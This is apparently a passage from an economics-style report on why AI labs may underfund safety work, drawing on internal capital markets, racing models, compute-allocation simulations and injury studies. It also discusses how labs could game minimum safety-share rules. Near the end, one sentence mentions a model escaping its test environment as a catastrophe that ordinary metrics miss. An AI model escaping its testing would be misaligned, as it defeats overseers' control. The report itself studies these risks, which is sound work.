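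Suppose a lab runs a coding assistant, a video generator and a safety team. The owners would value one more unit of compute at 3 for the coding assistant, 1 for the video generator and 2 for the safety team. A good chief executive would take compute from the video generator and give it first to the coding assistant and then, as extra compute became less valuable there, to the safety team. If the safety team later ran out of promising experiments and its next unit was worth only 0.5, the chief executive should take compute from it, so the team would lose resources without anyone behaving badly.

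According to Stein, winner-picking may work better when headquarters oversees a small and focused set of projects. Safety and product work are hard to compare, because safety work prevents harm that might never have happened, while product work brings in revenue. The measurement problem can therefore return even without a badly designed bonus. A chief executive who shares the owners' goals but sees only half of the safety team's results might value the team's next unit of compute at 1 instead of 2 and give it to another team.

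In *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, Dai, Giroud and colleagues show that an efficient headquarters should consider each unit's risk as well as its value, and that a company may give up a productive unit to obtain cash. A lab that was running out of money might reasonably favour work that customers pay for, at least for a while.

Moving resources has a drawback even when each move is sensible. Brusco and Panunzi (2005) model managers who value having funds under their control, and show that the prospect of losing those funds can weaken their incentives. A safety researcher who expects to lose her chips before a two-year project ends may choose a six-month project instead. A guaranteed budget like the one OpenAI pledged would encourage longer projects, but it would stop the lab from using the chips elsewhere when a project failed.

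The pessimistic view is that internal politics can send resources to the wrong units. In Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), lower-level managers act to protect their own interests, and the resulting "influence costs" include misallocated funds. A unit head might, for example, spend weeks lobbying for a bigger budget instead of improving her unit's work.

*The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) explains how strong units can end up subsidising weak ones. In its model, a unit head can spend time strengthening her bargaining position instead of running her unit. Little output is lost if the unit has poor prospects, because her time there would have produced little anyway. The chief executive therefore has to offer the heads of weak units more to keep them working. He could offer cash, but he also has interests of his own, and he may prefer to pay them with a bigger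 budget at the shareholders' expense. A later test, *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets II*, found that the distortion was more pronounced where managers owned small stakes.

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) argues that the outcome of power struggles within a firm depends on how different its units are. If units have similar resources and opportunities, headquarters moves money towards those with good opportunities, as in Stein's 1997 model. If they differ a lot, money may flow to the least efficient unit. A lab with a large customer business and a small safety team that earns nothing is diverse in this sense, so on this theory its headquarters is at greater risk of dividing resources badly.

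### Why safety teams could also gain

These theories don't imply that safety teams will usually get too little compute and staff. In Scharfstein and Stein's model, weak units get subsidies, so a safety team that looks weak because it earns no revenue may get too much compute, at least from the shareholders' point of view. But weak units in the model are those with poor investment prospects, and a safety team that prevents a catastrophe could be the company's most valuable unit even if it looks like the weakest in the accounts.

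Jensen's argument about empire building applies to the head of a safety team as well as to people who sell products. A larger team would give her more power, a better position in negotiations and more promotions to offer her staff. She might exaggerate a danger to get more chips, or keep chips that another safety team could use better.

A chief executive may want more safety work than the owners do. Jensen and Meckling include charitable contributions among the things managers may enjoy spending the company's money on. A chief executive who enjoys a reputation for responsibility and owns 2 percent of the company bears only 2 cents of each dollar of unprofitable safety spending. Someone who cared only about shareholders could reasonably call a large safety team an agency problem, though someone worried about the public might welcome it.

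Whether empire building hurts safety work probably depends on what kind of growth the chief executive is rewarded for. If he gains from higher sales, he has a reason to move chips from safety research to serving customers. If he gains mostly from controlling a large staff and a lot of compute, safety researchers count toward that total as much as other employees do. And if he can expand the whole lab, he may not need to take resources from safety teams, although their share of the total may still shrink.

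Bargaining power could matter more than the type of work. Most of Kahn's sources blamed the Superalignment team's worsening shortage on Ilya Sutskever's loss of influence, which fits the idea that influence brings resources. Scharfstein and Stein's prediction that weak units get subsidized fits less well, since the team earned no revenue and still had its requests refused. But this is a single case, and the team may have received more than it would have without Sutskever's earlier influence.

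The empire-building theory predicts a loss for safety work only with an extra assumption, such as that sales bring managers greater rewards than headcount does, or that safety leaders have less influence than product leaders. The multitask model also needs an assumption, that the results of safety work are harder to see, but this one is easier to defend because a lab can count its customers but not the catastrophes it prevented. The model does not apply to managers whose rewards don't depend on measurable results, although promotions and praise can have much the same effect as a bonus.

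### Telling bad incentives from efficient reallocation

Almost all of these theories, including efficient winner-picking, could explain a fall in safety compute. The most useful clue is probably what changed just before the fall. An efficient headquarters responds to news about the projects themselves, such as a failed safety experiment or a promising discovery elsewhere. If bad incentives are responsible, the cut may instead follow a change that doesn't affect the value of the safety work, such as a new bonus scheme.

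The timing of a cut can still mislead observers about its cause. A lab may cut safety compute before listing its shares because managers want to impress investors, or because it is short of money. A safety team may lose chips after its leader resigns because she was its best negotiator, or because she was its best researcher and its projects became less valuable without her. Internal records of what executives expected from each use of the compute would help to separate these explanations, especially if the executives wrote them before deciding.

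| Theory | What it predicts at a lab | What would distinguish it from efficient reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask pay | Managers with strong rewards for launches or revenue cut safety work with hard-to-see results | Managers with similar projects but flat pay keep the same work going |
| Stein's short-term pressure (1989) | Managers cut unpublished safety spending when the share price matters most | They spare published spending of no greater value, and restore the rest once the pressure passes |
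| Jensen's free cash flow | Managers expand the lab too far, and safety work may gain or lose | They fund expansion that they expect to lose money while refusing more valuable safety work |
| Scharfstein and Stein's rent-seeking | Unit heads bargain for compute, and weak units, perhaps including safety, get too much | A unit's compute changes with its head's bargaining power, although its projects are as good as before |
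| Rajan and colleagues' power struggles | Compute goes to less efficient units when units differ greatly | Executives move compute to projects that their own estimates rank lower |
| Stein's winner-picking (1997), the efficient case | Headquarters moves compute to the most valuable projects, sometimes away from safety | Earlier estimates that count safety benefits support the move, and compute returns when safety projects improve |

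## Models of competition between labs

A lab's owners may want safety work to get little compute because they expect caution to lose them business to competitors. Suppose they would give safety work 20 percent of compute if they had no competitors. If a rival gives it 2 percent and releases models sooner, customers and investors may leave for the rival, and the owners may decide to give safety work only 5 percent. A chief executive who then moves the other 15 percent of compute to model development is doing what the owners want. If the safety team already had that compute, this is still diversion. But it involves no agency problem, unlike the cases that theories of managers' incentives describe, in which managers depart from their owners' wishes.

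### A race to build the first AI

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) describes an early model of competition between labs. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

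A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score and skill adds up to μ, so if μ is 2, skill can make up to twice as much difference as dropping precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it might have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

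s = μ/(en)

or, if this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. If μ is 2 and e is 1, two teams take full precautions, while five teams choose s = 0.4 and have a 60 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the five teams' risk to 20 percent.

If each team knows its own capability, the weaker teams take more risks to make up for their weakness. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would make it worthwhile for the second team to cut precautions and overtake it. The formulas give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1:

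| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, but it makes the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking risks. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

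The race also becomes more dangerous in most cases when teams know more about capabilities. AI labs probably resemble the teams with public information, since they can test each other's released models. This is a weak argument against publishing the share of resources each lab spends on safety, because rivals would learn little from it about how close the race is.

The model has no owners or managers, so a disaster can occur in it without anyone disobeying instructions. But it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that fierce competition should lead AI companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident, partly because such work also improves the product. However, it argues that companies neglect research on catastrophic risks.

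### Speed, safety and the number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model the choice between speed and safety as a division of resources, which is closer to a lab's decision about compute. A firm that devotes more resources to speed is more likely to reach AGI first but has less left for safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they devote more of it to speed and the risk of doom rises.

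As an invented example, suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's spending on speed, and the winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the fraction of its resources that it spent on safety. A firm that loses gets nothing. In equilibrium, two equal firms each spend a third of their resources on speed, three firms spend 40 percent, and five spend 44 percent. A planner who ran all the firms would get the same prize whichever of them won, so the planner would spend on speed only to get the benefits of AGI sooner and would put the rest into safety.

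Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that, above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. For example, suppose two firms are racing with equal chances of winning. Winning is worth 10, and a catastrophe, which has a probability of 20 percent, is worth −100 to everyone. Each firm expects 0.8 × 5 − 20, or −16. If one withdraws and the risk stays the same, it expects −20, so it keeps racing, although both would be better off if neither raced. But if withdrawing lowered the risk to 15 percent, the firm would expect −15 and should withdraw. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about racing at a loss, and argues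 that well-designed legal liability could deter it.

More chips won't necessarily make up for labs devoting a small share of them to safety. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk of doom, depending on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms.

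Economists disagree about how the number of rivals affects risk. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found that going from one competitor to two creates the danger, but that adding more makes everyone less reckless. In that model, players choose how far to take an activity that kills everyone if it passes an unknown threshold, so each has to worry about the total. Splitting a fixed pool of resources is a different problem, and it isn't obvious which of the two is closer to AI development.

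### Who should give up compute

Gan's compute-allocation model divides a lab's compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and serving customers (i), so that x + s + i = 1. He starts from shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent, respectively, and asks whether the compute for extra safety research should come from capability research or from customers.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, during which the lab's compute doubles every six months. The danger at any moment is

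(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the monthly danger of having a model at its current level of capability, k is the danger of each further step in capability, and S is accumulated safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1 to S, which removes almost two thirds of the danger at every later level.

Taking the compute from customers keeps every new capability on schedule but gives them less service in the meantime. Taking it from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build before each new level, but the lab also spends longer at each level, and customers wait longer for the best models and for the chips that capability research will eventually free up. Halving capability research's share of compute delays the end by only 4.1 months, because the speed of research depends on the square root of its compute, and compute keeps growing.

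In the baseline, customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. If safety's share of compute stays constant, this loss allows the lab to raise that share from 5 to 14.8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If the lab does most of the extra safety work early, the probability falls to 51 percent. In that case, safety starts with more than a third of compute and gradually returns to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger, and customers lose less when the lab still has fewer chips and weaker models. With a starting probability of 25 percent, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

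Whether customers are the right source depends on how much compute they can use once capability research is finished. If they can use more than 63.5 percent of the total, finishing soon is worth a lot to them, and taking compute from customers costs less for each unit of danger removed. If they can use less, the cheaper source is capability research. Customers would get 95 percent if they could use all the freed chips, but would stay at 45 percent if the chips were unsuited to serving them. The threshold depends on several assumptions:

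| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Three quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, up from half | 75.2% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers faster (fourth root instead of square root) | 239.9% |
| Extra compute loses its value to customers more slowly (power of ¾) | 42.9% |
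| Customers can lose 34.5% of services | 106.5% |
| Takeoff takes 36 months | 60.9% |

Above 100 percent, a lab gives up less by taking extra safety compute from capability research than from customers, however much compute customers can use. At the baseline budget, the same is true if capability research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Gan notes that Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its compute budget on uses other than serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. This suggests that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, although the figure includes free users, internal use and safety work, so the research share could be below 64 percent.

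All these numbers come from a scenario, and the 75 percent is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a research group. Gan discloses that he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and says he checked all the output. A more important limit is that a single planner makes every decision in the model, and the lab has no aims of its own. The model can therefore be used to estimate the value of extra safety work, but not to explain why a lab does too little of it.

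### Competing labs and a common rule

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing labs in the same scenario. Each chooses its own research share, while safety stays at 5 percent. A lab considers only a third of the danger its speed creates, and finishing early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A lab with a year's lead over two equal rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third.

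In the model, competing labs put 50 percent of their compute into research, the takeoff lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If a common rule required every lab to use the research share that maximised their combined payoff, that share would be 0.06 percent, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 percent. Managers who race are following their owners' instructions, although all the owners would prefer that no lab raced. The owners would be better off under the rule even if they cared nothing for the public, because the share is chosen only to benefit the labs.

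Gan set the strength of competition to make racing labs put 50 percent into research, so the result isn't evidence that competition explains real labs' choices. He also fixed the safety share, so the model explains why labs might go too fast but doesn't directly explain why they might give safety too little compute.

In some models, competing firms pause or delay instead of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause if their capabilities are not too far ahead of a steadily rising safety threshold, and race if they are further ahead. In *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), competition can make firms release AI too early, but it can also make them release it too late, because each waits to learn from the other's experience.

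These models also address whether a cautious lab can influence its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect competitors to slow down if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab makes rivals slow down if the prize is large compared with their other potential gains, and speed up if it is smaller. Even when rivals slow down, one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that applies to every lab.

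### Minimum safety shares

A rule could instead set a minimum safety share for every lab. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project proposed in 2026 minimum shares of compute for transparent safety research and for customers, and a monthly ceiling on risk. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D budgets. That is over five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but the two aren't directly comparable, because a budget includes salaries and "ethical use" may cover work that Anthropic didn't count as safety.

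A lab could meet a minimum share of R&D compute for safety without doing more safety work. Suppose a lab uses 55 units of compute for R&D, 5 of them for safety, and a rule requires a third, or 18.3 units. Since safety and capability research are hard to separate, the lab could relabel 13.3 units of mixed work as safety. It could also shrink the R&D total, for example by reclassifying as inference 20 units used to generate training data. R&D would then be 35 units, and the lab would need only 11.7 for safety.

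If an inspector rejected both tricks, the lab could still repeat the same safety tests on otherwise idle chips. If the rule counted chips instead of performance, the lab could give safety researchers its oldest ones. It could also meet an annual minimum in December, after the year's most dangerous training runs were over. A minimum for compute alone also wouldn't stop the lab from moving its best safety researchers to a product team.

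Labs might also favour safety projects that make their models more capable. These projects can be good, but they make it harder to set the right minimum. Gan tested fixed rules chosen before the regulator knows how safety research works. At the baseline budget, if customers can use all the freed chips, a regulator who doesn't know whether safety work advances capability can choose a rule that leaves the probability of catastrophe 5.9 points higher than necessary.

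Even a minimum that labs met honestly might achieve less than expected. When Gan sets every competing lab's safety share at 25 percent, the labs raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving no compute for customers, and the probability of catastrophe falls only to 53.6 percent. No real lab would accept having no compute for customers, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoffs, so he probably overstates how much they would speed up. The AI Futures Project's minimum for customers would limit this shift to research.

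### Would better pay help?

Competition and agency problems can produce the same safety share, but they require different remedies. If competition is the only cause, managers are already doing what owners want, so aligning their pay with owners' interests would change nothing. A binding rule on all labs could change a lot if it limited the right thing, because a lab would no longer lose ground by being careful. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and doesn't limit speed, and Gan argues that it therefore won't slow the race.

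A binding rule would stop cuts to safety work whether they came from competition or from a manager acting against the owners' wishes, so a rise in safety work after such a rule wouldn't show which explanation was right. A change in executive pay would be more informative. If a lab stopped rewarding executives for launches and the share of its compute and staff devoted to safety rose while its rivals stayed the same, competition couldn't be the whole explanation.

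A lab's lead over its rivals can also help show whether it cut safety work because of competition or because a manager had a badly designed bonus. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a team with a bigger lead takes more precautions. A bigger lead gives a manager with a badly designed bonus no such reason to be more careful. Knowing what the board was told would also help, since managers have less reason to hide a cut that the owners want.

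Labs' support for regulation is weaker evidence for the competition explanation. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may want common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. But a lab might also support rules to improve its reputation or burden smaller rivals.

Competition and a flawed bonus could both reduce safety's share at once. Suppose owners would give safety 20 of 100 units without competition but only 10 with it. Suppose they also pay a manager under the bonus from the multitask example, which counts only half of the safety results. The manager would then give safety about 2.7 units. Fixing the bonus would raise this to 10, but only a change in the competition or a rule that bound every lab would bring it back to 20.

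## Statistical studies of listed firms

Listed companies in the United States publish quarterly earnings, and many must also log their workers' injuries. Economists have used these records to test whether managers cut useful spending under pressure from investors, as Stein's 1989 model predicts, and whether safety suffers when money is short. Most of the studies find that both happen. The effects on injuries are moderate, roughly 5 to 15 percent, and are averages over hundreds or thousands of firms. These findings make diversion at an AI lab more plausible but do not show that any lab has done it.

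### Earnings targets

Analysts forecast each listed company's earnings per share, and the share price can fall sharply if the company misses the average forecast by a cent or two. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives how they would avoid a miss. The answers covered 401 firms. Two thirds of the answers came from an email survey and the rest from a conference in New York in November 2003.

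The executives had to imagine that a quarter was nearly over and their company looked likely to miss its target. Of these executives, 79.9 percent said the company might cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance. While 55.3 percent would delay a new project even if that reduced its value slightly, only 7.9 percent would change accounting assumptions. One executive explained that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but can't readily challenge its ordinary business decisions. At an AI lab, moving chips from one team to another is an ordinary business decision.

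Another question was about a project with a 16 percent return at a company with a 12 percent cost of capital. The project would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average probability of going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
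| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so a company that cared only about long-term value would always accept it. The question is unusually informative because researchers who study real cuts can rarely show that the spending was worth keeping. The probability of accepting the project falls from 80 to 59 percent when it would make a company that was going to meet the forecast miss it. The probability is even lower when the company is going to miss by 50 cents anyway. This result surprised Graham and colleagues, and it suggests that many executives dislike reporting lower earnings regardless of the forecast.

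Executives at technology firms were less willing than other executives to take a project that would cause a miss. On average, they put the probability of taking it at 50.6 percent, compared with 61.2 percent at other firms, but the survey included only about 40 technology firms.

Asked why their company tried to meet earnings targets, 82.2 percent of the executives agreed that it helped the share price, 77.4 percent that it helped the management team's reputation, and only 40.1 percent that it helped employees earn bonuses. In interviews, several executives said that bonuses depended on internal targets higher than the analysts' forecast. Graham and colleagues acknowledge that an executive may find it easier to admit to worrying about the share price than about his own bonus. Still, if reputation matters this much, ending launch bonuses to protect safety work might leave a lab's managers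 almost as keen to launch.

The survey's main weakness is that it recorded what people said they might do. Only about one in ten of the executives responded, and those who did may not have been typical. Graham and colleagues argue that executives have little reason to confess to destroying value, so the true numbers could be higher. In *Earnings Quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2012) later surveyed 169 finance chiefs, conducted follow-up interviews, and put the share of firms that manage their earnings at about 20 percent. That is much lower than 80 percent, but the two figures are compatible, because most companies would probably cut something if they were about to miss a target, and in a given quarter most aren't about to miss one.

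### Shares that executives are about to sell

A chief executive has the most reason to worry about the current share price when he is about to sell shares. But comparing executives who sell with those who don't would be misleading, because an executive who privately expects bad news might both sell his shares and cut investment. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) therefore studies vesting, the point at which an executive becomes free to sell shares or use options that the company granted him earlier. Companies usually set vesting dates years in advance, and chief executives tend to sell some of their holdings soon after vesting.

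The study covers 26,724 observations from 2006 to 2010, each for one chief executive at one firm in one quarter. It compares quarters when a lot of equity vested with quarters at the same firm when little or none did. When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, annual growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2 percent of the firm's assets. This equals 11 percent of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year at the median firm, which had $856 million in assets.

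Edmans and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in these quarters, and that analysts raised their forecasts. Chief executives concentrated their share sales in a short window just after the good news. One would expect this sequence if they were cutting investment to sell their shares at a higher price.

The cuts could have a more innocent explanation. The chief executive might have been wasting money and stopped because he was concerned about the share price, or the board might have arranged for his shares to vest when it expected good projects to run out. Edmans and colleagues tested the second explanation by counting only equity granted at least two years earlier, since few boards can predict a bad quarter that far ahead. The link between vesting and investment cuts remained. They also found no improvement in other costs or in sales growth,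 so the cuts don't look like part of a general drive for efficiency. But they couldn't rule out that the firms were cutting waste, because they could see how much a firm invested but not whether the investment was any good. Outsiders who see a lab's safety compute fall likewise can't tell whether that compute was being used well.

The effect may be small because chief executives also had a lot to lose. On average, they held $5.7 million in unvested equity, compared with $785,000 that vested in a typical quarter. It would be foolish for them to seriously damage the company for the sake of one sale. The study combines all research and capital spending, so it can't show whether firms cut safety more than other areas.

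### Injuries when money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) point out in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* that companies don't generally track what they spend on safety. Some of the spending goes on equipment, but much of it is staff time for training, supervision and safety committees. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore counted injuries, using 43,721 annual reports for 2002 to 2009 from 25,380 US workplaces at 2,251 firms.

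They first looked at debt, because interest payments use up cash and lenders are less willing to lend to a firm that already owes a lot. They compared each workplace with itself in other years, so that they weren't comparing a sawmill with an office, and allowed for changes that affected its whole industry or state. When a firm's debt rose by 22 percent of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year, and 6.5 percent more injuries serious enough to keep someone off work.

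A firm's past debt predicted injuries but its future debt did not, so the injuries probably weren't causing the borrowing. This gives some support to the idea that debt affected safety. Firms with more cash had fewer injuries, but this pattern disappeared when Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time. They caution that these comparisons are not strong evidence that debt causes injuries.

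Better evidence comes from three events that increased or reduced some firms' cash for reasons unrelated to safety. For each event, Cohn and Wardlaw compared affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones.

| Event | Who was affected | Estimated effect on injuries | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tax cut in 2004 on profits brought home from abroad | Firms with foreign profits gained cash | 8.7% fewer | Affected firms may have differed in ways nobody measured |
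| Credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 | Firms with a lot of debt falling due lost cash | 11.9% more | The two groups' injury trends differed before the crisis |
| Oil price changes, 2002 to 2009 | Oil companies' other businesses gained cash when prices rose | 8.4% fewer | Only 150 affected workplaces, from 19 firms |

These percentages are for a change in cash flow of about 15 percent of a firm's assets, much more than the tax cut produced. The affected firms had foreign profits worth about 4 percent of their assets. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that the tax cut itself lowered injuries by only about 2.4 percent, and the 8.7 percent comes from scaling this up. The agreement between the three tests is more convincing than any one of them, since they involve mostly different firms and have different weaknesses.

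Cohn and Wardlaw also discuss a 2003 study by Filer and Golbe that reported the opposite result, with fewer violations of safety regulations at firms with more debt. The study's sample was small, and a firm can cut safety spending in ways that injure people without breaking a rule that inspectors check. The same could happen at an AI lab that gives its testers less time but fully complies with its published safety framework.

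Pressure can also come from lenders. Loan contracts contain conditions called covenants, and a lender gains influence over a company that breaks one. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that lenders' pressure to cut costs after such violations made workplaces less safe for ordinary employees. The managers may have been doing what the lenders wanted, so the finding fits poorly with the idea that managers neglect safety against their financiers' wishes.

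### Injuries when a target is close

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, link injuries directly to earnings targets. They used more than 35,000 annual observations of workplaces owned by 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They focused on firms that met analysts' forecasts exactly or beat them by no more than 2 cents a share, because earlier research had found these firms the most likely to have managed their earnings.

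OHS Insider's *New Study Finds Efforts Meet Financial Benchmarks May Undermine Safety* reports that about one in 24 workers at these firms suffered an injury, compared with one in 27 at other firms. The difference is about 12 percent, and Caskey and Ozel estimate it at 5 to 15 percent after adjusting for other differences between firms and periods.

Injuries were highest at the firms that only just met the forecast. The comparison group included firms that missed it as well as firms that beat it comfortably. If badly run or struggling companies simply had more accidents, one would expect the firms that missed to have the worst record.

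Caskey and Ozel found that the extra injuries were associated with heavier workloads and with unusual cuts to discretionary spending. The spending cuts may have taken money from safety training or supervision, which would be diversion in a fairly literal sense. Where workloads rose, the safety budget may have stayed the same while employees had less time to follow precautions. An AI lab that shortened its release cycle without cutting its safety team would be doing something similar.

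The weakness is that nobody assigned firms to the group at random. Analysts sometimes publish forecasts below what they expect, to stay on good terms with managers, so some firms in the group probably reached the target without doing anything special. Firms that land just above forecasts might also differ from others in ways that affect injuries. Caskey and Ozel's data show that the cuts and the injuries occurred together, but not that any manager decided to accept more injuries in order to make the cuts.

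They did find that the link was weaker where injuries cost the firm more. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they name three such settings:

- industries with strong unions, which negotiate and enforce safety measures;
- states where injuries lead to higher workers' compensation costs;
- firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk.

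This is probably the most useful result for policy. It suggests that the effect of a financial target depends on what else managers have to worry about, and that someone outside the firm can change that effect without changing executive pay.

Attention from investors may sometimes improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports that firms followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially if their internal governance was weak or their industry had few union members. Managers were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls when more analysts were present. This result and Caskey and Ozel's could both be true, because Caskey and Ozel measured how close a firm came to a target, not how many analysts followed it. Coverage may help if analysts ask about safety, and a target may still do harm if it leaves safety out. However, analysts may prefer to follow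 well-run companies, which could have fewer injuries anyway.

### Counted injuries and rare disasters

Injury rates are a good way to test whether pressure affects safety because injuries are common. In Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, the average workplace had 353 employees and an injury rate of about 4 percent, or about 15 injuries a year. Workplaces also record injuries under shared rules about what counts, whereas an AI lab that reports a safety share can choose how broadly to define safety work. Employers keep the injury logs themselves, though, so some injuries go unreported. If firms under pressure report a smaller share of their injuries, these studies understate the effect.

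The same method would not work for rare disasters. Suppose researchers compared two equally large groups of companies, and pressure raised the chance of a disaster by 12 percent in one group. To distinguish that effect from chance, they would need to observe around 600 disasters in each group. If each company had a 1 percent chance of a disaster per year, this would take about 60,000 company-years per group. Nobody will ever have that much data on AI labs.

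Cohn and Wardlaw cite research in which airlines with lower operating margins were more likely to have serious accidents. But that research covers a small number of firms in one industry, and even plane crashes are more common than the disasters that AI safety researchers worry about.

Workplace injuries and catastrophes also have different causes. The leading causes of workplace injuries are contact with objects, falls and overexertion. Wearing gloves and keeping floors dry will prevent many of these injuries, but won't prevent an explosion or stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. A company could lower its injury rate while neglecting the risk of catastrophe, and the lower rate would be falsely reassuring. The equivalent at an AI lab might be a fall in the number of rude or incorrect answers, which is weak evidence of how the model would behave if it had a chance to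 escape its test environment.

Companies also pay for some of the harm when their workers get hurt. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the firm roughly $99,000 through such things as lost working time, insurance and higher wages for dangerous jobs, though they caution that the figure depends on many assumptions. In a catastrophe caused by AI, most of the harm would fall on people who have no contract with the lab. Caskey and Ozel's results suggest that managers neglect safety more when harm costs the firm less, so on this point the injury studies may understate the danger at labs.

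Injury rates also don't measure how much a firm cut its safety work. If cutting safety spending by 10 percent raises injuries by 2 percent, the 5.6 percent rise associated with higher debt would imply a cut of about 28 percent. If the same 10 percent cut raised injuries by 10 percent, the implied cut would be only 5.6 percent. These studies are therefore better evidence that safety suffers under pressure than of how many resources managers divert from it.

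### Empire building or a quiet life

Jensen's theory of free cash flow predicts that managers will expand their companies too much if nobody disciplines them. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) tested what managers do when they get more freedom. Many US states passed laws in the 1980s that made hostile takeovers harder. Each law applied to companies incorporated in that state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same place whose owners had different legal protection from takeovers.

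Managers protected from takeovers closed fewer old factories but also opened fewer new ones, so they weren't building empires. They paid their workers more, particularly white-collar staff, and productivity and profits fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that many managers may prefer to avoid difficult decisions, such as closing a plant or fighting over wages.

This study has been seriously criticised for its use of the takeover laws. Karpoff and Wittry (2018) point out in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* that how much a law protected a firm depended on other laws, court rulings and the firm's own takeover defences. Allowing for this substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies that relied on such laws. The quiet life is still a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it is weaker than it once seemed.

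There is also evidence of wasteful growth. Harford (1999), in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions*, found that companies with unusually large cash reserves were more likely to try to buy other companies, and that these purchases reduced the buyer's value by about seven cents for each dollar of excess cash. He relied on share prices, so the result depends partly on whether investors judged the deals correctly.

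The two findings can be reconciled. A manager with too little supervision may well buy companies, which can be exciting and raises a chief executive's status, but avoid closing factories, which is unpleasant and makes enemies. Either tendency could hurt safety work. An empire builder at a lab might put spare chips into another product, and a manager who wanted a quiet life might avoid arguing for a launch delay that testers had requested. But the second manager might also leave an existing safety team alone, since breaking it up would cause trouble.

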